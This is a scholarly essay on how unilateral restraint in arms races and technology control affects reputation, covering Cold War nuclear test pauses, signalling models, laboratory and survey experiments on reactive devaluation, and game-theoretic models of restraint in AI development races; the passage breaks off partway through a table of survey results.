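# Reputational costs and benefits of unilateral restraint in arms races and technology control

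## Unilateral restraint and the audiences that judge it

Unilateral restraint means choosing not to develop, test, deploy, sell or permit a use of a technology, even though rivals have made no binding promise to do the same. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons although the United States had promised nothing in return, and President Ronald Reagan's administration dismissed the pause as propaganda. But according to research cited by Bidgood and Revill (2026) in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, the pause made the Soviet Union seem more peaceful to the public in the United States and allied countries.

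Whether restraint helps or harms an actor's reputation depends on the audience. Rival governments, voters, a firm's customers and the engineers it hopes to hire judge the same decision by different criteria, and they have very different means of rewarding or punishing it.

### What counts as restraint

Sur (1992), in *Disarmament and Limitation of Armaments*, defines a unilateral measure as a position or course of conduct that a state adopts on its own and can apply without negotiation or a matching gesture from others. This includes both legally binding renunciations and policies that a government can reverse at any time.

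A state that gives up a weapon under a treaty gets a commitment from the other side that it can enforce, which unilateral restraint does not provide. In practice the difference is smaller, because most arms treaties let a party withdraw at short notice and on broad grounds, and a pair of unilateral promises can sometimes replace a treaty. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 to limit long-range nuclear weapons, never entered into force, but separate commitments by the two governments had much the same effect for most of the following decade.

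A state that makes a conditional offer gives up nothing until its rival accepts. In November 1981 Reagan offered to forgo new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union removed some 1,100 of its own, a plan that officials called the zero option. Wittner reports in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that some members of the administration thought the plan's drafters wanted the Soviets to refuse so that deployment could go ahead, while others denied it. The offer alone could not show who was right, since the United States had given nothing up. Actual restraint can also be conditional. By March 1986, the Soviet pause in nuclear testing was to last only until the next American test, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't*, which made the pause close to a standing offer.

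Restraint also requires the ability to do otherwise. A state that lacks the engineers or the material for a bomb is not showing restraint by going without one, and a firm gives up nothing by promising not to release a system it cannot get to work. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a state or firm is holding back or is unable to proceed.

The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium sorts arms control measures partly by the stage of the arms cycle at which states take them, and unilateral restraint can be sorted the same way. A state can show restraint before it builds a weapon. In the collection *Arms Control Without Negotiation* (1993), Ramberg, Druckman and colleagues include Canada, Sweden, Switzerland and Germany among the countries that restrained themselves over nuclear weapons. A state can also develop a weapon but limit its testing, as France did when it suspended atmospheric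 nuclear tests in 1974. It can have a weapon but decline to deploy it, a policy Russia announced for intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and has since abandoned. It can go further and destroy its stocks, as the United States began to do with its biological weapons in 1971, after renouncing them in 1969.

Other forms of restraint limit how weapons or technology are used or sold, without changing the arsenal itself. In 1982 the Soviet Union pledged not to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of supplier states, refuse certain sales. A software company exercises similar restraint when it forbids customers to use its product for choosing military targets.

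These forms differ in how easily an actor can reverse them. A government can end a test pause immediately, but it needs years to rebuild a stockpile it has destroyed. They also differ in who bears the burden. Sur observes that when suppliers refuse to sell, the burden falls on states that never agreed to the restraint. A supplier may see its refusal as a sacrifice of income while the would-be buyer sees it as discrimination, so this form of restraint inherently gives the buyer a reason to criticize it.

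### Reputation, standing and credibility

A reputation is what others believe about an actor's lasting traits, inferred from its past conduct and used to predict its future conduct. In *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014) advise specifying the trait, the observers and the target, meaning the actor who holds the reputation. Credit for a pause may attach to a country or only to the leader who ordered it, in which case the country may lose it when that leader leaves office. Dafoe and colleagues conjecture that observers attach a reputation to whoever has most influence over the behaviour in question, so leaders should get more of the credit and blame in an autocracy than in a parliamentary democracy. Something similar may hold for a company with a dominant founder.

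Standing is the respect or rank that others grant an actor, whether or not they use it to predict what the actor will do. (Dafoe and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a place in a hierarchy of deference.) People can admire a state for giving up a cruel weapon and still have no opinion about what it will do in the next crisis. Where standing means rank, states compete for it. Ward observed, in remarks that the National Academies recorded, that one state's gain in status generally means a loss for others, which is not true of reputation. A rival therefore has a motive to belittle an act of restraint even if it privately believes the restraint is sincere.

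Credibility, which is narrower than either, is the extent to which others believe a particular statement or commitment. A good record helps, but a government with a poor one can still make a believable promise to give up weapons if it lets foreign inspectors watch it destroy them.

Four traits matter most when people judge restraint. Resolve is the willingness to stand firm in a dispute, and honesty is doing what one said one would do. Benign intent is the absence of a plan to exploit others, and competence is the ability to understand one's own interests and the technology involved. A single act can improve an observer's view of one trait and worsen their view of another. For example, a state that stops building a missile may seem both less dangerous and easier to coerce.

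Scholars have studied these traits unevenly. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), a review of recent books, argues that the field concentrates on resolve and neglects other important types of reputation. This gap is awkward for the study of restraint, because holding back is most likely to cast doubt on an actor's resolve but most likely to improve its reputation for honesty and benign intent.

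The usual accusations also concern different traits. Sur writes that experts and officials have long regarded unilateral measures with disdain and distrust, suspecting either naivety or propaganda. Critics who call a government naive accept its sincerity but doubt its judgment, and those who call its pause propaganda do the reverse. A government can answer the charge of propaganda by giving up more and making its restraint harder to reverse, but people who already thought it naive will see that as a bigger mistake.

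### Who judges, and what they control

The main audiences for a state and for a firm have different things to offer and to withhold.

| Audience | What it can give | What it can take away |
|---|---|---|
| **For a state** | | |
| Rival government | Restraint of its own, serious negotiation | The military balance, if it uses the pause to get ahead |
| Rival's public | Pressure on its leaders to reciprocate | Tolerance for talks |
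| Allies | Diplomatic support, bases, troops | Trust in the state's protection |
| Third states | Votes at the United Nations, imitation | Cooperation, especially after a refused sale |
| Home public | Votes | Office |
| Officials and armed forces | Faithful execution of the policy | Secrecy and discipline, through leaks or resistance |
| **For a firm** | | |
| Customers, including governments | Contracts, loyalty | Revenue |
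| Investors | Capital and patience | Funding, or the managers' jobs |
| Staff and recruits | Skill, willingness to stay | Talent, through resignations and refusals |
| Officials and regulators | Access, favourable rules | Market access, through investigations or exclusion |
| Competitors | A matching pause | Customers and staff |

Independent experts judge both states and firms, and although these experts have little direct control, other audiences often adopt their opinions. In the late 1960s, about 5,000 people signed a scientists' petition for a review of American chemical and biological weapons policy. The petition added to the pressure on the US government before it renounced biological weapons.

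An actor that uses restraint to win over one audience can unsettle another. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS 1986), which monitored foreign media for the American government, judged that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had extended his test pause mainly with Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States in mind. It also noted that he was making an unusual effort to justify the extension to Soviet citizens, which suggested that the policy puzzled them.

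Most of these audiences are also divided. When Gorbachev proposed in January 1986 to abolish nuclear weapons, the Reagan administration argued internally for more than a month. According to the National Security Archive, some officials saw the plan as another propaganda move, while Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, thought it was serious. A summary such as "Washington dismissed it" can leave out a disagreement that large.

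Governments can also misjudge an audience. Before President George H. W. Bush withdrew short-range nuclear weapons in 1991, his defence secretary, Dick Cheney, and Cheney's staff thought that keeping such weapons in forward positions was essential to reassuring allies. Bidgood and Revill note that pressure to remove them was already building inside NATO.

### Why the effects are hard to measure

Nobody can observe a belief directly, and officials have reasons to misstate theirs. A government that wants to keep testing gains nothing by admitting that it thinks the other side is sincere. Private papers are better evidence, but Dafoe and colleagues point out that people in meetings rarely say what everyone there already knows, so a settled reputation may seldom appear in the minutes. Partly for this reason, they are cautious about archival studies by Ted Hopf, Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press,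 which found little clear evidence that policymakers judged other states' resolve by their past behaviour.

Leaders choose their acts with the likely reaction in mind, so the observed cases of restraint can understate its political penalty. Suppose ten governments consider a pause and four expect to lose the next election over it. Those four go on building. The other six pause, and a historian who studies only those six finds that pausing loses few votes. Dafoe and colleagues make this argument about leaders who back down in a crisis, where this selection pushes the measured penalty towards zero. The argument applies equally to restraint, and the bias is largest where leaders have most control over what their state does.

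Governments nearly always have mixed motives for unilateral restraint. The aims Bidgood and Revill list include stability, pressure on adversaries, lower defence spending and a leader's political legacy. When Bush cut the US nuclear arsenal in 1991, he was worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal after a failed coup, and he also wanted to save money. Foreign observers could not know how much of the cut was due to goodwill.

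A state also sacrifices less when it gives up a less useful weapon. A week before President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, his National Security Council met and judged their "military retaliatory value" to be "not great", and the United States still had a large nuclear arsenal. Praise for such a step is weak evidence of how audiences would treat a state that gave up something it needed.

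Later events also affect how people remember an act of restraint. In November 1969 nothing indicated that Nixon's decision would lead to a treaty. States signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention in 1972, and the renunciation is now hard to describe as anything but a step towards it. Judgements of the Soviet test pause also changed over time. In the first weeks, Time's *Disarming Tiff* described an unexpected public relations advantage for Moscow, whereas a 1986 newspaper report, *Soviets put a smile into peace talk*, described the pause as falling short of the propaganda success the Kremlin expected. The scholars who credit it with softening Western distrust published in 1990, as the Cold War was ending, and in 1998, after it was over.

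Parker, Gong and Mui (2022), in *Addressing Reputation's Reputation in Management Research*, note that good measures of a firm's reputation are hard to find. Sales and share prices are easy to find, but they move for many reasons. If a company refuses a military contract in the same month that it launches a popular product, researchers cannot separate the two effects using sales figures alone.

### What each kind of evidence can show

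Formal theory shows what a rational observer should conclude from an act of restraint, given assumptions about what a sincere actor and an insincere one would each lose by it. It can establish that an inference makes sense, but finding out how often real people draw it requires other methods.

Survey experiments handle the selection problem best. A researcher describes a foreign leader's gesture to a large sample and randomly varies one detail, so any systematic difference in the answers must come from that detail. These experiments lack realism because respondents read a short account of an imaginary situation and have nothing at stake in their answers. Ordinary polls cover real events but cannot show what the same people would have thought if the event had not happened.

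Archives let historians compare what officials announced with what they wrote to one another, but the records are uneven. Bidgood and Revill found less material on Moscow's reasons for the 1985 pause than on Washington's reasons for rejecting it. Many of the relevant files on pledges made since the Cold War are still closed, so researchers rely on speeches, votes and imitation by other states. After the United States pledged in 2022 not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, the UN General Assembly adopted the idea in a resolution the same year. The resolution was a visible response, but states have their own reasons for voting for such texts.

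Comparative studies can look for the conditions under which restraint succeeds, but they rest on few cases. Bidgood and Revill compare three, all American or Soviet, and warn against generalising from them. With technology firms, the results can be seen sooner, since a lost contract or a wave of resignations may follow within weeks. But much of the information comes from the companies themselves or their competitors, who have an interest in how events are portrayed.

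## What theory predicts about the reputation of those who hold back

Theorists disagree about how restraint affects reputation mainly because they assume different kinds of rival. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the American political scientist Robert Jervis described two models of rivalry that lead to opposite conclusions about whether a state should hold back.

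### Frightened rivals and aggressive ones

Jervis called the first picture the spiral model. Both states mainly want to be safe, but each arms in case the other attacks. Each knows its own weapons are defensive and assumes the other side knows this too, so it sees the rival's buildup in response as aggression. A state that stops building can interrupt the spiral. Its rival then has less to fear, and may also decide it had misjudged the state's intentions.

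In the deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor looking for a weak opponent. It takes a concession as evidence that it can get more by pushing, so a state that holds back loses its reputation for resolve and faces a larger demand later. Writers usually illustrate the spiral model with Europe before 1914 and the deterrence model with Hitler after the Munich agreement of 1938.

Both pictures can be right, but about different rivals. A government deciding whether to pause often does not know which kind of rival it faces, and a mistake in either direction harms it.

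Holding back can also be dangerous for reasons unrelated to reputation. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models two states that decide in each period whether to build a unit of arms and then whether to attack. Each knows exactly what the other wants, so a rival learns nothing new about a state's character from its restraint. In one version, a state that only wants security faces a "greedy" state that values conquest for its own sake. If only the security seeker builds, the race ends peacefully. If only the greedy state builds, it attacks or extorts concessions.

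How far a state can safely hold back in this model depends on military technology. Fearon's simplest version has two identical states that would each gain from conquering the other. If an attacker needs three times the defender's arms to win, each state builds one unit and stops, because a second unit would not be enough for a successful attack. If 1.5 times is enough, each must build three units before it can safely stop.

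### How far one gesture can shift a belief

Reputation matters once the states are unsure whether they can trust each other. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, models two states that deal with each other twice, with less at stake the first time. A state is trustworthy if it would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it. Neither state knows whether the other is trustworthy, but a trustworthy state can show that it is by taking a limited risk in the first round. Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

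A small calculation shows why the difference in willingness matters so much. Suppose a rival thinks a state benign with probability 0.5, and the state then suspends its missile tests. A benign state would certainly do this, but a malign one might do it too, to lull the rival. Say the chance of that is 0.8. By Bayes' rule, the rival's new belief that the state is benign is

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.56.

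The pause has barely changed anything. If a malign state would imitate it with a probability of only 0.2, the same calculation gives

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83.

The effect of a pause also depends on the rival's starting belief. If the rival initially puts the chance that the state is benign at 0.1, the more convincing pause raises that only to 0.36. The rival will think the state is probably benign only if the chance of imitation is below about 0.11. So a state with a bad reputation has to give up more to earn the same trust.

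Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other's intentions, doubt that conciliatory gestures help. Others reply that a benign state should always be able to find a gesture that is risky enough to convince without being reckless. Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out this dispute in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, and their laboratory tests of Kydd's model strongly supported the direction of the effects it predicts.

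The calculation covers only one trait, benign intent, and one audience, the rival.

### Making restraint expensive to fake

In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling argued that states could make their commitments more credible by tying their own hands, as Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes tying hands from what he calls sinking costs.

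Leaders tie their hands when they make a commitment that will hurt them if they break it. A president who promises on television not to deploy a new missile loses support only after breaking the promise. That loss is the audience cost. Leaders sink costs when they spend something they can't recover, whatever they decide later. Fearon's example is mobilising troops, which is expensive whether or not a war follows. A government that wants to show restraint could demolish a new missile factory at its own expense.

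Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more types by asking when the actor incurs the cost and whether its later actions change it. An actor incurs installment costs in the future, whatever it does. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. An actor incurs reducible costs at the start but can recover them by doing what it said it would do. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters spends money now but suffers less if it carries out its threat to fight.

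Most of these examples are about threats, where the sender wants to look willing to fight, but similar signals can show restraint. A state could pay every year for foreign inspectors to live beside a closed weapons laboratory, though its rival would have to believe that the payments would continue. As an example of a reducible cost, *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the United States could keep many of its AI chips as a deposit in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The hosts could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word.

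Real signals usually mix several types. The demolished factory is a sunk cost, but it also ties the government's hands by making a return to production slower and more expensive. Quek tested each type separately on 1,707 American adults, who read about an imaginary country threatening war over territory. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made the threat more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. The experiment did not test whether people judge promises of restraint in the same way.

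A sacrifice shows sincerity only if it hurts insincere actors more than sincere ones. Spending a lot of money is not enough by itself, since a rich aggressor can afford it as easily as anyone. Giving up time or capability has an advantage over spending, because an actor that plans to exploit a lead loses more by standing still than one that only wants to be safe.

### Osgood's steps and Schelling's unspoken bargains

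The psychologist Charles Osgood wanted to get around the weakness of any single gesture by making many. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) he proposed Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, or GRIT, a plan for a state to lower tension through a series of small steps. Its main rules were these:

- Declare the general aim of reducing tension, and announce each step in advance.
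- Invite the rival to answer in kind, but do not make the step depend on its agreement.
- Carry out each step on schedule, and choose steps that the rival can check.
- Continue for some time even if the rival does nothing.
- Keep enough nuclear and conventional force to answer an attack, and resist any attempt to take advantage.
- Vary the steps, and take larger risks only as the rival reciprocates.

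Some of these rules address the charge of propaganda. A government that announces a date and keeps to it builds a record of honesty, even if its rival distrusts its motives. Other rules address the charge of weakness, since a state that keeps its deterrent and pushes back when challenged is harder to mistake for a weak one.

Kydd's arithmetic shows what a series of steps might add. Suppose a malign state would imitate each step with probability 0.8, deciding afresh each time. A rival that initially put the probability that the state is benign at 0.5 should raise it to 0.56 after one step and 0.75 after five. But if a malign state decides only once, at the start and with the same probability, to imitate every small step and wait for a large prize, the rival's estimate stays at 0.56 however many small steps it sees. The steps therefore have to grow, which makes the plan risky. Psychologists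 later tested parts of the plan in the laboratory.

In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) asks less of the rival than Osgood does. He argues that the Soviet Union and the United States shared an interest in avoiding accidental war and in removing the advantage of striking first, and that this interest "does not depend on trust and good faith". He suspects that the two sides would find it harder to reach an understanding if they pretended to trust each other.

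Schelling's main example was the pause in nuclear testing that the United States and the Soviet Union were then observing without a treaty. Neither had a right to inspect the other, but each could expect that if it resumed testing, the other would too. Schelling pointed out that a signed agreement would have relied on much the same penalty. He also found other restraints of this kind. American bombers on patrol stayed behind lines that the Soviets could presumably recognise, and neither side jammed the other's military communications.

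An unwritten bargain needs simple terms. Schelling thought that if each side chose which yields, altitudes and places to avoid in nuclear tests, they were unlikely to choose the same limits, or limits they both considered equal. A complete halt to testing is easier to recognise and copy. The rival must also understand the purpose of the restraint, which is harder to convey when the measure is not simply a reduction in arms. Schelling imagined the United States putting more of its missiles on submarines, where they would be less vulnerable, so that it would be under less pressure to fire them quickly. The Soviets might see only a larger programme and not realise they were being invited to do the same.

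An actor in Schelling's scheme needs its rival to believe that it will hold back for as long as the rival does and no longer. It does not need a reputation for kindness. A reputation for resolve supports its restraint, whereas the deterrence model treats resolve and restraint as opposed.

### Why restraint might earn no reputation

Jonathan Mercer doubts that an adversary's good behaviour can change its reputation. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) he argues that people attribute acts they dislike to the actor's character and acts they welcome to circumstances. An act can create a reputation only if people attribute it to character, because circumstances change and so are no guide to what the actor will do next.

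Mercer wrote about resolve, using cases from crises before the First World War. If his argument also applies to restraint, a state that holds back could gain no reputation with its rival and lose some with its allies. Observers attribute actions they dislike to a state's character and actions they like to its circumstances. They would see an adversary that builds a missile as aggressive, but if it stopped building, they would conclude that it ran out of money or feared the reaction. Allies who feel exposed by a state's restraint would dislike it, and may therefore decide that the state is unreliable.

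Reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it, works in a similar way. Both affect the observer's estimate of the chance of imitation in Kydd's calculation. If an observer thinks any government in the same difficulties would have paused, that estimate is 1, and a belief that began at 0.5 stays there.

This suggests that Mercer's argument works best when a plausible outside pressure can explain the restraint, as it nearly always can when a state gives up something obsolete or expensive. Critics have a harder time explaining away the restraint of a prosperous state that gives up a weapon it was about to deploy. Mercer would answer that people who want to keep their opinion of an enemy can always find some outside pressure to credit, and only historical cases can show how often they do. In *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*,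 Deborah Larson agrees that distrust can lead policymakers to dismiss cooperative signals, but thinks they can overcome it through a series of small agreements that let each side test the other's good faith without risking much.

Daryl Press reaches a similar conclusion to Mercer's through different reasoning. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005) he argues that leaders in a serious crisis give little weight to an adversary's record. They ask whether the adversary has the power to carry out its threats and whether its interests at stake are large enough to make the effort worthwhile. His cases include the crises of the 1930s and the confrontations over Berlin and Cuba.

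If Press is right, restraint matters only by changing the balance of power. A state that dismantles half its missiles becomes less able to carry out certain threats, and others will notice. A state that stops testing for six months but keeps its arsenal intact should see little change in how others judge its threats. Press's theory therefore counts against both the hope that a pause will build trust and the warning that it will make a state look weak in the next crisis.

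Press and Mercer both explain how leaders judge threats. Leaders may judge benign intent differently, because a government planning its forces ten years ahead cannot infer a rival's future aims from the rival's present capabilities and has more reason to look at its past conduct. Neither theory deals much with publics, investors or staff, who lack intelligence reports and may rely more on visible conduct.

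### Standing won by good conduct

Restraint may still raise a state's standing even when it doesn't earn the state a reputation. Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko developed this idea in *Shortcut to Greatness* (2003), a study of Soviet foreign policy under Mikhail Gorbachev. They draw on social identity theory, a branch of psychology that studies how low-status groups try to raise their status. A group can imitate those above it, compete with them directly, or try to excel at something else and persuade others to value it, which Larson and Shevchenko call social creativity. They argue that Gorbachev used this last approach to seek a leading place for the Soviet Union as the champion of a new and more peaceful international order, when the country could not match the West economically.

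A state can declare that disarmament is a mark of greatness, but this earns it no status unless high-status powers agree. They have a reason to refuse, because they compete with it for rank.

William Wohlforth, Benjamin de Carvalho and colleagues examine smaller states in *Moral Authority and Status in International Relations* (2018). A country such as Norway cannot gain rank by outbuilding the great powers, but it can gain standing as a good state that helps maintain the international order. Great powers may grant this recognition willingly because they benefit from the help and lose no rank to a small country. Wohlforth and his colleagues therefore question whether one state's gain in status is always another's loss.

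These theories suggest that restraint improves an actor's standing most when those judging it do not see it as a competitor. That is more likely for a middle power that forgoes nuclear weapons than for a superpower that halts its nuclear tests. The theories also suggest that actors may hold back to win approval, and critics can accuse those who visibly want it of showmanship.

### Three models of AI races

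Three papers from 2026 apply game theory to restraint in AI development. Only the one by Patell and Guest includes reputation. The other two describe strategic response, in which rivals change course because one actor's restraint alters their own prospects, without anyone revising their opinion of another's character.

Patell and Guest consider a United States that expects to gain overwhelming power from AI. A rival that fears for its survival might start a preventive war, so the United States wants to promise not to use its advantage to destroy other states. The restraint applies only to how the United States uses the technology, which it would still build.

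They identify two problems with such a promise. The first, the power shift, is that the United States would face very different incentives once it had the advantage. A penalty that looks severe today might be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The second, the type shift, is that US leaders or their aims may change, so evidence that the present government is benign may be of little use in judging a later one.

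In their formal model, a state knows privately whether it is restrained or aggressive, and a rival decides whether to attack first. Sunk costs cannot signal restraint in this model. An aggressive state gains more from avoiding a preventive war because it could later exploit its advantage, so it will make any sacrifice that a restrained state would make. This is the reverse of the condition that makes reassurance possible in Kydd's model.

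Tying hands can work only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from exploiting the advantage. Both types of state then make the promise and keep it. This protects the rival but doesn't improve the other side's reputation for benign intent, because the rival still hasn't learned which type it faces.

The type shift can undo even this. In the model, the rival holds off from attacking only while the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive is no greater than the harm of preventive war divided by the harm of being crushed. If the rival thinks being crushed would be ten times as bad as the war, it attacks when that chance exceeds 10 percent.

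Patell and Guest argue that a record of restraint makes a promise more believable, and that losing a good reputation is part of the penalty for breaking it. They doubt that this penalty would be large enough alone. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary when the country gained by it, and a state with overwhelming power might no longer care what others think. They are more hopeful about less extreme conditions. A rival that is unsure whether such power is possible, or whether the United States would abuse it, needs much less reassurance to refrain from war.

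*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing laboratories instead of states. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Faster research improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin every lab. A lab that survives keeps a stake in its own business whether or not it wins.

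When one lab slows slightly from an equal start, its rivals slow too only if the prize divided by the stake is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), where *N* is the number of labs. Below that value they speed up.

| Number of labs | Prize ÷ stake must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 |

With two labs, if one holds back, the other slows down too, however small the prize. The two start with even odds, where a little extra speed improves a lab's chances most. Once one holds back, the other's odds rise above even, so it gains less from hurrying. It also has more to lose in a catastrophe, because it now expects to win. With four labs, each starts with a one-in-four chance. If one holds back, the other three move closer to even odds, where extra speed helps them more, so they speed up unless the prize is so large that the fear of losing it in a catastrophe outweighs this gain.

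Gan's main example has three labs and a ratio of exactly 3, so the other labs respond to a large act of restraint but not to a small one. If one lab cuts its research from 50 percent of its computing power to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three had to make the same cut. The lab that holds back therefore achieves 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would. Gan chose the starting figure of 75 percent as the upper end of a range, so the results are an illustration of the mechanism, not a forecast.

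The labs in Gan's model cannot earn trust, customers or recruits by being careful, because their payoffs include only the prize, the stake, the delay and the risk. If good conduct brings a real firm business, the model overstates what the firm gives up by slowing down, though it may understate the loss if customers leave for a faster competitor.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would serve a state's own interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, which would harm both states, while a state that pauses and still wins has no such risk. Whether a moratorium serves a state's interest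 depends mostly on how bad losing control would be compared with how good winning safely would be.

They find four possible situations. If both states fear a loss of control enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If neither fears it enough, both race. If their fear falls between these levels, the outcome depends on trust, because each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. In the last situation, the leader pauses because it fears disaster and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races to catch up.

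The paper's formulas can be applied to two equally capable states in a winner-take-all race, at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty it illustrates. A state should then join a pausing rival if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. It should pause while its rival races only if losing control would be at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between these figures is a wide range in which it should pause only if its rival does. With the higher level of uncertainty, the second figure falls to about 2.2, because racing no longer gives such a decisive advantage.

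A state that "pauses" in this model can still win, only more slowly and safely, which makes pausing look more attractive than a complete halt would be. The states also choose only once, so neither can build a track record. But between 1.6 and 8.9, the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do, and a reputation for honest restraint could change those expectations.

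## Experiments and polls on how rivals and voters judge restraint

Psychologists began testing Charles Osgood's plan for small, announced concessions (GRIT) within a few years of its publication in 1962. They wanted to know whether a suspicious opponent would reciprocate or take advantage. Later researchers studied what leaders risk with their own voters by holding back, and some have put similar questions about artificial intelligence to Americans and to Chinese students.

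### Announced concessions in the laboratory

Most of the laboratory tests used a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The basic version offers only two choices, so players cannot make small concessions. In the 1960s Marc Pilisuk and his colleagues built a version that resembled an arms race, in which players could disarm gradually by converting missiles to peaceful use. Some pairs of students disarmed together, others stayed armed, and a few ended up in between.

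In *Inducing Trust* (1968), Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick used a game of this kind to test Osgood's plan. Some students played a programmed opponent that either matched their moves or went slightly further towards disarmament than they had. In some conditions the opponent also truthfully announced its next move. The students were most cooperative when the opponent was conciliatory and announced its moves, though simple matching also did well.

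The success of matching is a problem for supporters of unilateral restraint, because a player who only matches never makes the first concession. But matching can't start cooperation between two sides that are already arming, because if each copies the other, both go on arming until one breaks the pattern.

Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, ran a series of experiments on GRIT in the 1970s and 1980s. In *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold 1979), 96 people, half of them women, played thirty rounds against a simulated opponent. In the first ten rounds, the opponent cooperated half the time. In the next ten, it either continued this way or announced a conciliatory policy and kept to it, with some retaliation. In the last ten, it always cooperated with everyone, so any difference between the groups in those rounds had to come from what the opponent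 had said and done earlier.

Across the series, Lindskold found that announcing a cooperative intention raised cooperation and that repeated conciliatory acts built trust. Equal power helped protect the conciliatory side from exploitation. These findings support several of Osgood's rules, including his rule about keeping enough force to answer an attack.

The evidence on retaliation is less clear. In another laboratory game, players penalised an opponent, who responded with an equal penalty, a larger or smaller one, or none. The opponent then sent a series of honest promises to cooperate. Players who had received an equal penalty were at first more cooperative than those who had received a larger or smaller one. The difference soon faded, and the experimenters thought this was because the opponent never retaliated when players exploited its promises. An opponent that had not retaliated against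 the initial penalty did not do significantly worse than one that had retaliated equally. A mild response to provocation therefore did not make the opponent a target, at least in a short game played for points.

The experimenters had programmed all these opponents to be trustworthy once they began making promises. The tests show that people can learn to trust an honest partner, but they are weaker evidence about a government that fears its rival is building false trust before a large betrayal. The students also faced a stranger, with no history of hostility to overcome.

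### How an adversary's name changes a proposal

Lee Ross, Constance Stillinger and colleagues at Stanford University studied what happens when there is such a history. In 1986 they told American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons, varying only the name of its author. They asked whether the plan favoured the United States, favoured the Soviet Union or treated both fairly.

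| Supposed author | Share who thought the plan even-handed or good for the United States |
|---|---|
| President Ronald Reagan | 90% |
| Neutral policy analysts | 80% |
| The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev | 44% |

Approval of a proposal was 36 percentage points lower when it was credited to Gorbachev than when it was credited to neutral analysts, and 10 points higher when it was credited to Reagan. Ross and Stillinger called the drop reactive devaluation.

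Some of this reaction may have been reasonable inference rather than prejudice. A Soviet leader would be unlikely to propose a plan that harmed the Soviet Union, so the fact that he proposed it is some evidence about its terms. People who could not judge the military details themselves had reason to use that evidence.

A second set of studies makes this explanation look incomplete. In the 1980s, many Stanford students wanted the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in apartheid South Africa. Researchers described two compromise plans to students, telling some that the university was about to adopt the first and others that it was about to adopt the second. Students tended to see whichever plan they expected as the smaller concession. Both plans were the university's, so its identity could not explain the difference. People seemed to value a concession less when it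 was about to be granted.

This second effect may be more troublesome for a state that practises restraint. If the state stops testing a weapon, its rival may decide that testing never mattered much and that deployment is the real issue.

Ifat Maoz, Andrew Ward and colleagues (2002) found a similar pattern in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Jewish Israelis rated their own government's peace plan less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians.

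These experiments tested reactions to proposals, which may hide unfavourable terms. Reactive devaluation may be weaker for an act that a state has already carried out, because the act is easier to verify. But sceptics can still question the state's motive, and a later pair of experiments examined how they do so.

### Which leaders a rival's public believes

In April and May 2021 researchers asked American adults how the United States should respond if Russia closed some of its military bases in the Arctic. The scenario was set in 2027, and Russia acted first without any promise in return. The researchers randomly described the Russian president as a hawk, who favoured military solutions, or a dove, who favoured diplomacy. They also varied the number of bases he closed. Participants then chose whether the American president should build more bases, keep the same number or close some.

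The first experiment had 2,389 participants and gave Russia the stronger position in the Arctic, with nine bases to seven. The second had 2,186 participants and gave the stronger position to the United States.

| American position at the start | Bases Russia closes | Support for closing American bases | Extra support if the Russian leader is a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 1 of 7 | 37% | 16 points |
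| Stronger | 5 of 7 | 45% | 12 points |
| Weaker | 1 of 9 | 18% | 3 points (not statistically significant) |
| Weaker | 7 of 9 | 44% | 6 points |

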